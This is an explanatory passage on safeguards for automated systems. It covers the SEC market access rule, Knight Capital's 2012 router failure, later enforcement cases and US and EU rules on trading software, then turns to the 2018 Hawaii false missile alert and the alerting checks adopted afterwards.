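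A broker can also divide the limit among exchanges, for example by allowing this customer $200,000 at each of five. The separate filters do not share a running total, so the broker can't raise the limit at one exchange when the customer has spent less at another.

Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) requires the broker's systems to reject orders that appear to be mistakes. The SEC's example is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. A check against the current price would catch this. The paragraph also covers duplicate orders and unusual totals over a short period. These checks matter when a program sends many orders that each look normal.

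The rest of paragraph (c) concerns legal requirements. For example, a broker must block orders that would break a trading halt, allow only authorised people to use its trading systems, and ensure that its surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.

Paragraph (d) gives the broker "direct and exclusive control" of these filters. The broker may buy software from an independent supplier, but it may not rely on software that the customer built or can adjust, because the customer would then be policing itself. Under a narrow exception, customers that are registered brokers themselves may take over some legal checks, such as watching for insider trading by their own clients, if they have better information about those clients. The broker that provides the access must keep control of the credit limits and the checks for mistaken orders, and it remains responsible for any checks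 the customer takes over.

Paragraph (e) requires firms to review their controls at least once a year. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule. Several commenters wanted a risk or compliance officer to sign instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted senior management to take responsibility.

These requirements have changed little since 2010. The SEC's *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026) proposes to abolish the trade-through rule, which aims to prevent trades at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. The proposal would also amend the market access rule, but only to conform with that change. The market access rule refers to the trade-through rule in an exemption for brokers that route orders between exchanges, so the amendment would probably leave the main controls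 unchanged.

### How the router failed

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its router, SMARS, split customers' instructions, known as parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function named Power Peg but left its code on the servers.

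Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the customer's parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if activated, Power Peg would keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled.

In 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order. The flag would start the new function on servers with the new code, but it would start Power Peg on any server that had only the old code.

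Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time over several days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

Knight's staged rollout did not reveal the error, probably because the exchange's program had not yet started and customers had no reason to send orders with the flag. The new code also worked properly wherever Knight had installed it, so watching those servers more closely would not have exposed a fault on the server that Knight had missed. A staged rollout helps only if each stage gets realistic use and someone checks every machine that should have changed.

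Knight had another chance to find the error on the morning of 1 August. From about 8:01 a.m., pre-market orders caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived, so nobody acted on them.

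When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but the router did not receive this information. The 212 parent orders led to 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, which is about 19,000 trades per parent order. The SEC's announcement describes the 4 million as orders, but one order can be filled in several trades, so the number of orders may differ.

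Knight's technology staff tried to find the cause while the router was still trading, and they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Power Peg was still present on those servers, so orders with the flag now activated it on all eight servers instead of one.

A kill switch could have helped because Knight's staff could have used it without knowing what was wrong. They would only have needed to see that the router was sending far more orders than customers had requested. Instead, they had to diagnose a seven-year-old programming error while the losses grew.

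Knight's trades also affected other investors, some of whom got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones. In 75 stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for more than 50% of trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

### Which requirements Knight broke

The SEC matched the failures to the rule as follows.

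| What Knight lacked or did wrong | Paragraph |
|---|---|
| It had no automated limit on the whole firm's capital that could block orders | (c)(1)(i) |
| It had no adequate check for mistaken orders as they left the router | (c)(1)(ii) |
| It had no adequate procedures for installing code, preventing the use of old code or responding to an incident | (b) |
| Its written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong | (b) |
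| Its reviews did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned | (e)(1) |
| Its chief executive did not certify that the controls complied | (e)(2) |

Knight had filters, but most checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so they passed. The router created the unwanted trades after the last effective check. The SEC said one way to close this gap would have been a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

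The filters also included a check that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best current quote. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would have been a weak defence, because a program can do great damage by trading repeatedly at ordinary prices.

A limit on the size of each order would not have helped either. Knight's 4 million executions came to 397 million shares, or about 100 shares each. Only a control that checked many orders together could have detected the problem.

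The SEC did not charge Knight with breaking paragraph (d). Knight's failure came from its own software, and no customer was bypassing its systems or adjusting its filters, the danger that had first prompted the rule.

The weak reviews help explain why these gaps lasted. Before the July 2011 deadline, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. Listing existing controls can't reveal missing ones. The list was also incomplete, and one trading desk did not appear in the written description until July 2012.

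Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when that desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise, sent out automated quotes based on it on Monday morning, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The faulty wording of the chief executive's certificate mattered less. In March 2012 he signed a statement that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, which is weaker than saying its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed the firm was compliant. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for him, so the correct wording would probably not have led anyone to examine the router.

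### The $2 million limit

The router's unwanted trades went into an internal account called the 33 Account, which held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position (the value of the shares it owned plus those it had sold short), but the limit was not connected to the router and could not stop an order.

By the end, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. A rough calculation shows how quickly it passed the limit:

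($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ (45 × 60 seconds) ≈ $2.5 million a second.

At this average rate, the position would have passed $2 million in less than a second. It ended at more than 3,000 times the limit. This calculation is an illustration, not an SEC finding. The router did not trade at a constant rate, and Knight may have both bought and sold some of the same shares, which would make its final position smaller than the amount it traded.

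A person watching a screen was a poor substitute for an automatic halt. Noticing the problem and disconnecting the router within one minute would have been very quick, but at the same average rate, the position would already have reached about $150 million. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its final position. At that rate, a $150 million position would have cost it about $10 million, and a $2 million position about $140,000. The losses would probably have been even smaller, because trading fewer shares would have moved prices less.

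Senior staff at Knight saw positions building up in the account when the market opened, but the account also held positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring program, PMON, did not display the limits or alert staff when someone exceeded them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate.

Connecting the $2 million limit to the router might sometimes have interrupted legitimate trading for Knight's customers, because the account collected several kinds of temporary position. But the rule allowed Knight to choose a different figure, as long as the limit was suitable for the firm as a whole and connected to its order systems. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in under a minute at the average rate.

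### The penalty and the consultant

The $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. Other brokers probably learned more from the loss than from the penalty.

The order's other main requirement, a review by an independent consultant, could have affected Knight's systems more directly. Knight had to pay the consultant to review its order routers, its capital limits and their connection to order entry, its response to incidents, and how it developed and installed software. Regulators later issued separate guidance on some of these software practices. Knight could propose an alternative to any recommendation it objected to, but the consultant made the final decision. Knight needed the SEC staff's approval to dismiss the consultant, and it could not hire the consultant for other work for two years after the engagement.

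The consultant also had to return after the changes and report on whether Knight was following them. This addressed a weakness in the rule, which leaves brokers to assess themselves, but only at one firm and only after that firm had failed.

### Limits too high to matter

Merrill Lynch's case shows that a broker can connect its limits to its order systems and still have almost no protection if those limits are too high. Merrill's orders caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). In one stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days of normal trading.

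On 17 May 2013, a Merrill trader worried that an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko might not go through. The trader entered a new order for 150,000 shares without cancelling the old one. Anadarko's price fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second. Fortune (2016) reported that Merrill's control would have allowed an order of 10 million shares. A limit of 50,000 shares, which Merrill later adopted for some of its trading strategies, would have blocked the second order.

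Senior managers of Merrill's business units set many of the limits on their own units' orders, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. They had a reason to set the limits high, since a blocked order can annoy a customer and cost the unit money. In July 2011, the limit for most orders in one unit was $250 million per order.

Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the largest SEC penalty under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The bank said its controls complied with current rules and regulators' expectations, according to Fortune. The SEC had already penalised Goldman Sachs ($7 million), Latour Trading ($5 million), Morgan Stanley ($4 million) and Wedbush ($2.44 million). Merrill's disruptions began soon after Knight's failure and continued after the order against Knight, so neither event led the bank to fix its limits promptly.

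A more recent case is less dramatic but more troubling because the faults lasted for years. In 2026, TD Securities (USA) agreed to pay $85,000 to settle charges by the exchange Nasdaq Texas. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* dates the faults from November 2021 to April 2026. They began at Cowen, a broker that later merged into TD Securities.

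The firm's filter allowed orders of up to 500% of a stock's average daily volume, and the firm later cut that limit to 30%, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. For a stock that trades 79,000 shares a day, the cut would have lowered the largest permitted order from 395,000 shares to 23,700. The firm's price check also did not cover orders that clients amended electronically.

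FindKnowDo reported that Cowen had settled with four self-regulatory organisations in September 2023 over some of the same faults. Cowen had told them that it had fixed the problems or was fixing them, but it did not do so. FX News Group, however, reported that neither firm had a relevant disciplinary history. If FindKnowDo's account is right, the earlier settlements failed to correct a known fault. The new fine was small for a firm of this kind, even at the $225,000 total that includes a related matter.

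FINRA, which examines brokers, still finds some of Knight's and Merrill's mistakes across the industry often enough to warn about them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, part of its 2026 oversight report, describes firms that set unreasonable limits and firms that cannot explain how they chose theirs. Some exclude certain types of order from their checks or rely on a supplier's filters without understanding how they work. Others raise a customer's limit during the day and have no reliable way to return it to normal. FINRA does not count the firms with each fault, so its list cannot show whether compliance is improving.

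### Is "reasonably designed" too loose?

These cases support the criticism that the rule lets brokers set limits too high to have any effect. A regulator may not discover such limits until a mistaken order gets through, as at Merrill, and may then take years to impose a penalty.

The SEC chose the flexible wording because a limit that suits a broker serving small investors could block much of the normal business of one serving high-frequency traders. Most commenters who discussed the standard supported it, though some complained that the rule was vague about when brokers needed separate limits for particular stocks or sectors. Limiting orders to the same number of shares in every stock would work badly, because an order for 50,000 shares is trivial in some large companies but would overwhelm the market in a small one.

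Regulators could set a default limit without imposing the same number on every broker. For instance, they could require a broker to block any order above 30% of a stock's average daily volume unless the broker had recorded a reason for a higher limit. Examiners could then check whether each broker had applied the default or recorded a reason for exceeding it.

Enforcement is already moving toward making firms justify their limits. TD Securities' price check allowed a 5% difference for shares above $50, while Nasdaq Texas's own guideline for clearly mistaken trades was 3%. According to FindKnowDo, the exchange objected that the firm had not reasonably explained the gap. FINRA also expects firms to document why their limits are reasonable and to consider price bands and a stock's normal trading when choosing them.

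Brokers can also use a soft block, which holds a suspicious order until an employee decides whether to release it. This makes a low limit more practical because large but genuine orders can still go ahead. FINRA recommends that staff record their reasons and that a supervisor review them. Until July 2025, TD Securities had no adequate system for doing this, so regulators could not easily tell whether its traders were examining the orders or just clicking through the warnings.

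Stricter limits would have helped more at Merrill than at Knight, whose $2 million limit was low and whose individual trades were tiny. Knight needed a check on the combined effect of many child orders, linked to a system that could stop them. FINRA now describes a control of this kind, in which a broker records the market price when it sends the first child order and then monitors how far later ones move the price. FINRA lists this as an effective practice, so brokers may use a different control if they can show it is reasonable.

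## What rules now govern changes to trading software?

The market access rule requires brokers to block certain orders, but it does not specify how to write, test or install the software that sends them. In the United States, the most detailed rules on those steps apply to exchanges, while brokers such as Knight have general duties and voluntary guidance. The European Union places detailed duties on trading firms.

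### What exchanges must do

Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, governs the technology that the US securities markets share. The SEC proposed it in March 2013, seven months after Knight's failure, and adopted it in November 2014, according to the SEC's *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024). The government's online code of regulations, the eCFR, has the current text under *Regulation SCI* (2014). The rule covers stock exchanges, FINRA, the clearing agencies that complete trades, and the processors that combine market data. It also covers larger alternative trading systems, such as those that handle at least 1% of the dollar volume in US-listed stocks in four of the previous six months.

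These organisations must test every change to their covered systems before release and keep internal controls over changes. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, they must send the SEC a report on the material changes they have completed, begun or planned. The report is for information only, and the SEC does not approve the software. The organisations must also estimate how much capacity they will need and run stress tests to check that their systems can process transactions accurately and on time.

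If a covered system fails, breaks the rules or suffers an intrusion, the organisation must notify the SEC immediately and send a written account within 24 hours. It must promptly tell the members it thinks a failure has affected, or all its members if the event is major. Its final report includes an estimate of how much money others lost. If an event has a trivial effect, the organisation need only keep an internal record and, in most cases, include a line in a quarterly summary.

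Recovery plans must include backup systems in a different region. After a wide-scale disruption, the plans should allow trading to resume by the next business day and critical systems to resume within two hours. Critical systems include those that run opening auctions and trading halts. Exchanges must also require their most important members to help test the backup plans at least once a year.

Regulation SCI does not require a staged rollout or a kill switch, so an exchange may install a tested change everywhere at once. The regulation also did not prevent a manual error from causing the New York Stock Exchange to miss its opening auctions in January 2023, although tests of new code would not necessarily have caught that error.

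### Why Knight would still be exempt

Regulation SCI does not include broker-dealers among the entities it covers, and FINRA confirmed in 2015 that it does not apply to their algorithmic trading. Knight's router would therefore have been exempt, even though the firm handled about ten times the volume that brings an alternative trading system under the regulation. If Knight had run a large enough alternative trading system, the regulation would have applied to that system but not automatically to the rest of the firm.

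The reason for this distinction is that a broker's customers can send their orders through another broker when its computers stop working, but nobody can replace the exchange that runs a stock's opening auction. The argument is weaker when a broker's computers keep sending faulty orders, as Knight's router did, because those orders can affect people who aren't its customers. Knight's router moved prices for investors who had never chosen to deal with Knight.

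In 2023 the SEC proposed to extend Regulation SCI to some large broker-dealers. It withdrew that proposal and 13 others on 12 June 2025. The law firm Proskauer lists the Regulation SCI amendments among the withdrawn proposals in *SEC Withdraws Fourteen Rule Proposals*. Swan and Appelman (2025) explain in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals* that the SEC would have to publish a new proposal and take comments again before adopting such a change. In July 2026 the regulation's text still left out broker-dealers.

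### FINRA's advice to brokers

In March 2015 FINRA published *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* for brokers that trade with algorithms, based largely on problems its staff had found in examinations and investigations. The guidance recommends that someone other than the programmers test new code, in a system separate from live trading. Where feasible, a firm should begin with a small pilot and trade more only as the results confirm that the algorithm works. Meanwhile, the firm should watch the affected account closely and be able to switch the algorithm off in very few steps.

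None of these practices, including the pilot, is compulsory by itself, and a broker that follows them all may still break the binding rules behind them. Those rules are the market access rule and FINRA's Rule 3110, which requires firms to supervise their business. FINRA says firms must have suitable procedures for reviewing and testing their algorithms, but it lets them decide the details. It still recommends the same practices on its *Algorithmic Trading* page.

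FINRA's registration requirement, by contrast, is binding. People primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm must register as Securities Traders, as must those who supervise that work day to day. FINRA set out the requirement in a filing that the SEC (2016) published, and the SEC approved it that April. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *New FINRA Registration Requirement*, registered designers must also take continuing education.

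Registration makes it easier to hold a named person responsible for an algorithm and helps ensure that this person knows the trading rules. It does less to prevent installation mistakes. The technician who missed one of Knight's eight servers probably would not have had to register if his only job was to copy finished code.

### Kill switches at the exchanges

After Knight's failure, US exchanges began to offer their members kill switches, which typically let a broker stop all its orders on an exchange. Some exchanges also let a broker limit its total exposure, and they automatically block its orders when it reaches that limit. These tools are generally optional and supplement the controls that the market access rule requires brokers to have.

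An exchange's kill switch works even when the broker's own systems do not. An exchange could have counted Knight's incoming orders even while the firm's monitoring program was falling behind. However, a broker that trades on ten exchanges may need ten switches and a way to operate them together.

A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, so at Knight, blocking new orders would have helped more than cancelling existing ones. Stopping all trading can also create risk, for example by blocking a sale that would have protected the firm against a fall in prices.

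### How the CFTC gave up detailed rules

The CFTC tried to write detailed rules for algorithmic trading in futures but abandoned them. In 2013, after the Flash Crash and Knight's failure, it asked the industry more than 120 questions about its controls, according to Faegre Drinker's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. In December 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). The rule would have required firms trading their own money with algorithms to register with the agency, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020).

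The proposal would have required risk controls at the trading firm, the futures broker and the exchange. It would also have required trading firms to keep their source code and give it to the CFTC on request, without a subpoena.

The first version of Regulation AT drew 54 comment letters. After a public meeting in June 2016, the CFTC received 19 more, all of which raised concerns. A revised version that November required controls at two levels instead of three, but many commenters still called the rules too prescriptive and too expensive. On 25 June 2020, the commissioners voted 3–2 to withdraw the regulation, according to FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020).

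On the same day, they proposed three broader principles, which they adopted that December. The final text is in the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021). These principles bind futures exchanges and affect trading firms only through the exchanges' own rules:

- An exchange must have rules for its traders that aim to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions caused by electronic trading.
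- It must put all electronic orders through risk controls before they can trade.
- It must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

The exchange's rules and controls need only be reasonably designed for these purposes. In *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the proposal contained no fixed list of controls and did not make an exchange liable just because a disruption occurred.

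CFTC chairman Heath Tarbert defended the change in a statement attached to the agency's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). He argued that Regulation AT would have locked in a list of controls drawn up in 2015, although trading volumes had since grown by more than half and computers had become much faster. He also said exchanges understood the risks better than the agency did and had their own reasons to keep trading orderly.

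The second argument is stronger than the first. A rule can name a type of control, such as a cap on the number of messages, and let each firm choose the figure, so that the figure need not go out of date. The EU did this in 2016, and its regulators still use the same list of controls. Exchanges probably know more than the CFTC about their own systems, but they earn fees from the traders they would have to restrict.

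Detailed rules help firms and examiners because both can see what is missing. Under a general principle, an examiner must argue that a firm's choice was unreasonable, which may be difficult until something has gone wrong. Commissioner Rostin Behnam asked whether the new principles differed materially from existing practice and complained that important terms were undefined, according to Mayer Brown's *CFTC Proposes New Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020). Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who supported the principles, believed that every futures exchange already had such rules and controls and that the proposal merely codified them.

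Trading firms opposed easier government access to their source code partly because it may be their most valuable property, and they feared that a government copy could leak. They also objected to losing the protection of a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court. Supporters of easier access argued that investigators sometimes need the code quickly to find out why a program went wrong, and that regulated firms already have to show examiners many other confidential records.

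Knight's case gives little support for letting regulators routinely access source code. The fault was that its servers were running different versions of the code, so an inspector reading the new program would not have found it. After a failure, regulators can usually get the code by subpoena, although this may take longer. A log of changes would be less sensitive than the code and, in a case like Knight's, probably more useful.

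### What the EU requires of trading firms

Since 3 January 2018, the EU has required investment firms that trade with algorithms to log every material change to their trading software, including what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The requirement comes from *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading.

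Under the European Commission's rules for new and substantially updated algorithms, Article 5 requires a firm to have a method for testing that the algorithm will not behave in unintended ways and will keep working when markets are under stress. Someone chosen by senior management must authorise the release. Article 6 requires the firm to test whether the software communicates correctly with the trading venue. Article 7 requires the firm to run tests for unintended behaviour and disorderly trading away from the live system.

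Article 8 comes closest to requiring a staged rollout. Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must set limits on:

- the number of financial instruments it trades
- the price, value and number of its orders
- the positions it builds up
- the number of venues it uses.

The regulation's introduction calls for "cautious" limits and closer monitoring, even when an algorithm has already worked at another venue. But neither the introduction nor Article 8 gives figures for the limits or sets a minimum wait before a firm can raise them. A firm could therefore choose limits too high to matter, as Merrill Lynch did in the United States, although the firm's regulator could object.

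Once the algorithm is running, Article 12 requires the firm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unfilled orders at every venue. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order, so that it can stop one program without stopping the others. A companion regulation requires trading venues to have kill switches too.

Articles 15 and 16 would also have been especially relevant to Knight. Under Article 15, a firm must limit how many times an algorithmic strategy can repeat. When the strategy reaches the limit, the system has to switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Almost any sensible limit would have stopped Knight's router. Article 16 requires alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. At Knight's average rate, the unwanted position would have grown by about $12 million in that time.

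The EU does not appear to have amended the regulation since 2017. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, treats the regulation's requirements as current. The briefing is non-binding and is meant to help national regulators apply the requirements consistently. Software that only chooses where to send an order does not count as algorithmic trading, but software that splits large orders does, so the rules would cover a router like Knight's.

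ESMA describes a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risks or compliance. Its examples include new instruments, a different data supplier, changes to the kill switch and a retrained machine-learning component. Firms should also watch for small adjustments that together amount to an untested material change.

After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls. In 2024 they found that most firms used these controls but that, despite detailed rules, practices often differed and were not always robust. ESMA now says firms must have hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. A block does not count as hard if the trading desk can release the order by itself.

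### One code change under three sets of rules

Suppose a US exchange, a US broker and an EU investment firm each change the code that records completed trades. A bug in the new code leaves some trades unrecorded. At the exchange, filled orders stay open, so members buy or sell more than they intended. At the two firms, customers' orders still appear unfilled, so the router keeps buying shares.

| | US exchange | US broker-dealer | EU investment firm |
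|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test the change and apply internal change controls | Follow its own procedures, which must be reasonable | Test separately from live trading and with the venue, obtain approval, and set deployment limits |
| During release | Monitor its systems for disruptions | Automatically block orders that exceed credit or capital limits or appear mistaken | Apply pre-trade limits and a cap on repeated trades, produce alerts within five seconds, and have a kill switch ready |
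| After release | Report material changes each quarter and notify the SEC of a disruption immediately | Correct weaknesses in its controls and review them every year | Keep a record of the change and assess its systems every year |

Now suppose that at each of the two firms the bug causes 50 unwanted trades a second, each for 100 shares at a price of 40 in local currency. The unwanted position grows by 200,000 a second:

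50 trades × 100 shares × 40 = 200,000.

The EU firm limits the new code's position to €1 million during its first week, so trading stops after five seconds. The US broker releases the code with only its normal capital limit of $50 million, so if its check for duplicate orders misses the problem, trading continues for 250 seconds. The broker could have followed FINRA's advice and begun with a $1 million pilot, which would also have stopped trading after five seconds. The EU firm would have kept trading for 250 seconds if it had chosen a limit of €50 million.

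No position limit applies at the exchange, because the mistaken trades belong to its members. Staff have to notice the fault and decide whether to halt trading. The exchange must then send the SEC a written account within 24 hours and tell the affected members what happened.

The market access rule sets no such deadline for the US broker. Regulation 2017/589 requires the EU firm to report security breaches but not ordinary software faults. However, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required it to report major computer incidents since January 2025.

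## Who may send a public alert since Hawaii, and what checks apply?

Since April 2020, federal law has given the federal government primary authority to warn the public of a missile attack. State and local governments still send their own alerts about fires, evacuations and other emergencies, and each decides how many people must approve one. Hawaii adopted a two-person rule in January 2018. The FCC recommended the same precaution to other governments for their most far-reaching alerts, but no federal rule appears to require it.

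### How a drill became a live alert

Hawaii's emergency agency, HI-EMA, often ran missile drills without telling its warning officers in advance. A supervisor would phone them, pretending to be US Pacific Command, and an officer would then send a test message that stopped at FEMA's IPAWS gateway. James Wiley, an FCC attorney, told the FCC's commissioners how this routine went wrong on 13 January (Wiley 2018, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*).

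The midnight shift had already completed one drill that night. Its supervisor decided to run another during the 8 a.m. shift change, when the officers would find it hardest to respond. The day supervisor, who mistakenly thought the drill was for the departing officers, was not in place to oversee it. At 8:05 the midnight supervisor phoned the day shift and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included the words "this is not a drill".

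Three officers heard the recording over a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 he chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed a prompt to confirm that he wanted to send the alert, and he clicked "yes". The prompt was the same for tests and did not show him the alert's text again.

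The officer refused to speak to the FCC's investigators, so in January Wiley would not say whether his account was credible. By April the FCC had accepted his account. Its final report said the officer "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

Which remedy would have worked depends on what the officer believed. If he meant to send a test, a differently coloured screen or a more specific question might have stopped him. But he would have answered "yes" even to a specific question if he thought a missile was coming. Requiring a second officer's approval would probably have stopped the alert in either case, because the others knew it was a drill. Nicole McGinnis, deputy chief of the FCC's public safety bureau, told a Senate committee that a second sign-off would have prevented it (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

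### Why cancelling the alert did not inform the public

HI-EMA's staff discovered that the alert was live when the officer's own phone sounded at 8:08. They cancelled it at 8:12, but the cancellation only instructed broadcasters' and mobile carriers' equipment to stop repeating the message. This had little effect because, according to McGinnis, the four national carriers and most broadcasters had passed the alert on within seconds of receiving it.

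People who had seen the warning needed a new message. HI-EMA took 33 more minutes to send one over the same channels.

| Time | Minutes | What HI-EMA did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:12 | 5 | Discovered the mistake, told the governor and Pacific Command, and cancelled the alert |
| 8:12–8:27 | 15 | Phoned county agencies and broadcasters, and posted a correction on social media |
| 8:27–8:31 | 4 | Discussed which type of message to send and reached FEMA |
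| 8:31–8:45 | 14 | Wrote and sent the correction |

FEMA caused little of this delay. Once HI-EMA got through, everyone on the call agreed in 45 seconds to send the correction as a Civil Emergency Message, one of the standard alert categories. A HI-EMA deputy chief later wrote that he had sent the correction after getting FEMA's "authorization". FEMA asked him to write instead that he had received guidance, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General.

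More of the delay came in the 15 minutes before that discussion. HI-EMA posted on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, but the posts reached only people who were checking those sites. The governor shared the post at 8:24 and later said he had not known his Twitter password. Meanwhile, calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's phone lines. Its employees had access to priority phone services meant for emergencies, but none reported using them, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018).

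The underlying problem was that nobody had planned for a false alert. A state review led by Brigadier General Kenneth Hara found that HI-EMA had started its missile drills in 2017 without a plan for cancelling an alert or declaring an all-clear (Civil Beat, *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency Needs an Overhaul*, 2018). A prepared message could have saved most of the last 14 minutes, and a procedure requiring staff to use the alert system first could have saved most of the 15 minutes.

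The few broadcasters that did not relay Hawaii's missile warning had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically. McGinnis told the senators that these stations would do so from then on. Automatic forwarding should help a real warning reach more people faster, but it also removes a point at which someone might have held back a false one. Neither EAS nor WEA lets a broadcaster or carrier decide whether an alert looks wrong, so the checks have to come before the alert is sent.

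### Hawaii's new procedures

By the end of January 2018, HI-EMA required two credentialed warning officers to sign in and validate every alert and test. Covering tests makes sense because an officer who means to send a test can choose the live version by mistake, as happened in Monterey Park, California.

The agency also required that supervisors receive advance notice of drills and oversee them. It wrote correction templates for EAS and WEA, suspended missile drills, and later appointed a new administrator.

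HI-EMA asked its software vendor to separate tests more clearly from live alerts. Wiley found that other agencies commonly used a separate login or program for live alerts. Some products also marked the test screen with watermarks or colours. These features help an officer who has lost track of which system is open, but they would not have changed the mind of the officer in Hawaii.

A two-person rule can fail if both people rely on the same false information. If the recording had left out the word "exercise", all three officers might have believed the attack was real, and any two of them could have approved the alert. The FCC's final report therefore also recommended limiting which employees may write or change drill messages. A stronger check would be for the second officer to call Pacific Command back on a known number before approving the alert.

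The rule can also slow a correction. In 2018 one deputy chief wrote and sent the correction remotely. If Hawaii applies its rule to every alert, he would now need a colleague's approval, which makes the prepared template even more important.

The state's later review of the false alert was less thorough than its legislature wanted. Lawmakers asked for a task force to investigate and to submit a preliminary report before the 2019 session and a final one before the 2020 session. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency asked for a delay, did not submit the preliminary report, and offered its strategic plan as the final report.

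### FEMA's conditions for alert software

Besides signing FEMA's agreement and getting its permissions, a government that wants to use IPAWS must complete online training and choose compatible software. In 2018 FEMA had approved products from 23 vendors. It had checked only that each product could write a correctly formatted message and send it through the system.

FEMA knew that this test was too narrow. Besides preview and cancel functions, its 2015 letter to vendors had recommended warnings about expired software licences and screens that were easier to understand. A second letter in 2018 added more features, including a log of past alerts and the ability to send one alert through several channels. It "strongly" encouraged vendors to comply but still did not require them to.

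Hawaii's software could already cancel an alert, and the vendor had trained HI-EMA's staff properly, but the inspector general was concerned about the rest of the country. In June 2017, for example, Florida officials tried to send a child abduction alert to 54 counties without knowing that their software could reach only 31 at a time, so the other 23 received nothing. Two Texas counties needed FEMA's help to send alerts during Hurricane Harvey that August because their vendor had not trained them well enough.

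Lack of practice probably made these problems worse. Between April 2012 and January 2018, governments and federal agencies sent 34,845 alerts to phones, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General. All but 716 were weather warnings or child abduction alerts. Those 716 averaged less than one for each of the 1,030 alerting authorities, so many local officials had probably never sent a real evacuation order or chemical warning.

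The inspector general wanted FEMA to impose its software and training requirements on vendors. FEMA chose to put them in its agreements with alerting authorities instead, and expected to finish the new wording by 31 October 2019. A county that bought software without a cancel function would break its agreement with FEMA, while the vendor would only risk losing a customer. This approach could still work if enough counties refused to buy such products.

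The inspector general accepted this plan but kept both recommendations open until FEMA could show the new wording. It is unclear whether the office closed them.

FEMA has added at least one condition that carries a penalty. According to a FEMA sign-up chart, alerting authorities must demonstrate every month, in a test laboratory, that they can use IPAWS, and any that miss three months in a row lose access to it. This addresses the lack of practice, but it does not stop a well-practised officer from sending a false alert that he believes is true.

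### What Congress changed

The ALERT Act, a Senate bill from February 2018, would have given the federal government sole control of missile alerts. It would also have required FEMA to recommend best practices to state and local governments for verifying emergencies and for sending, changing and cancelling alerts.

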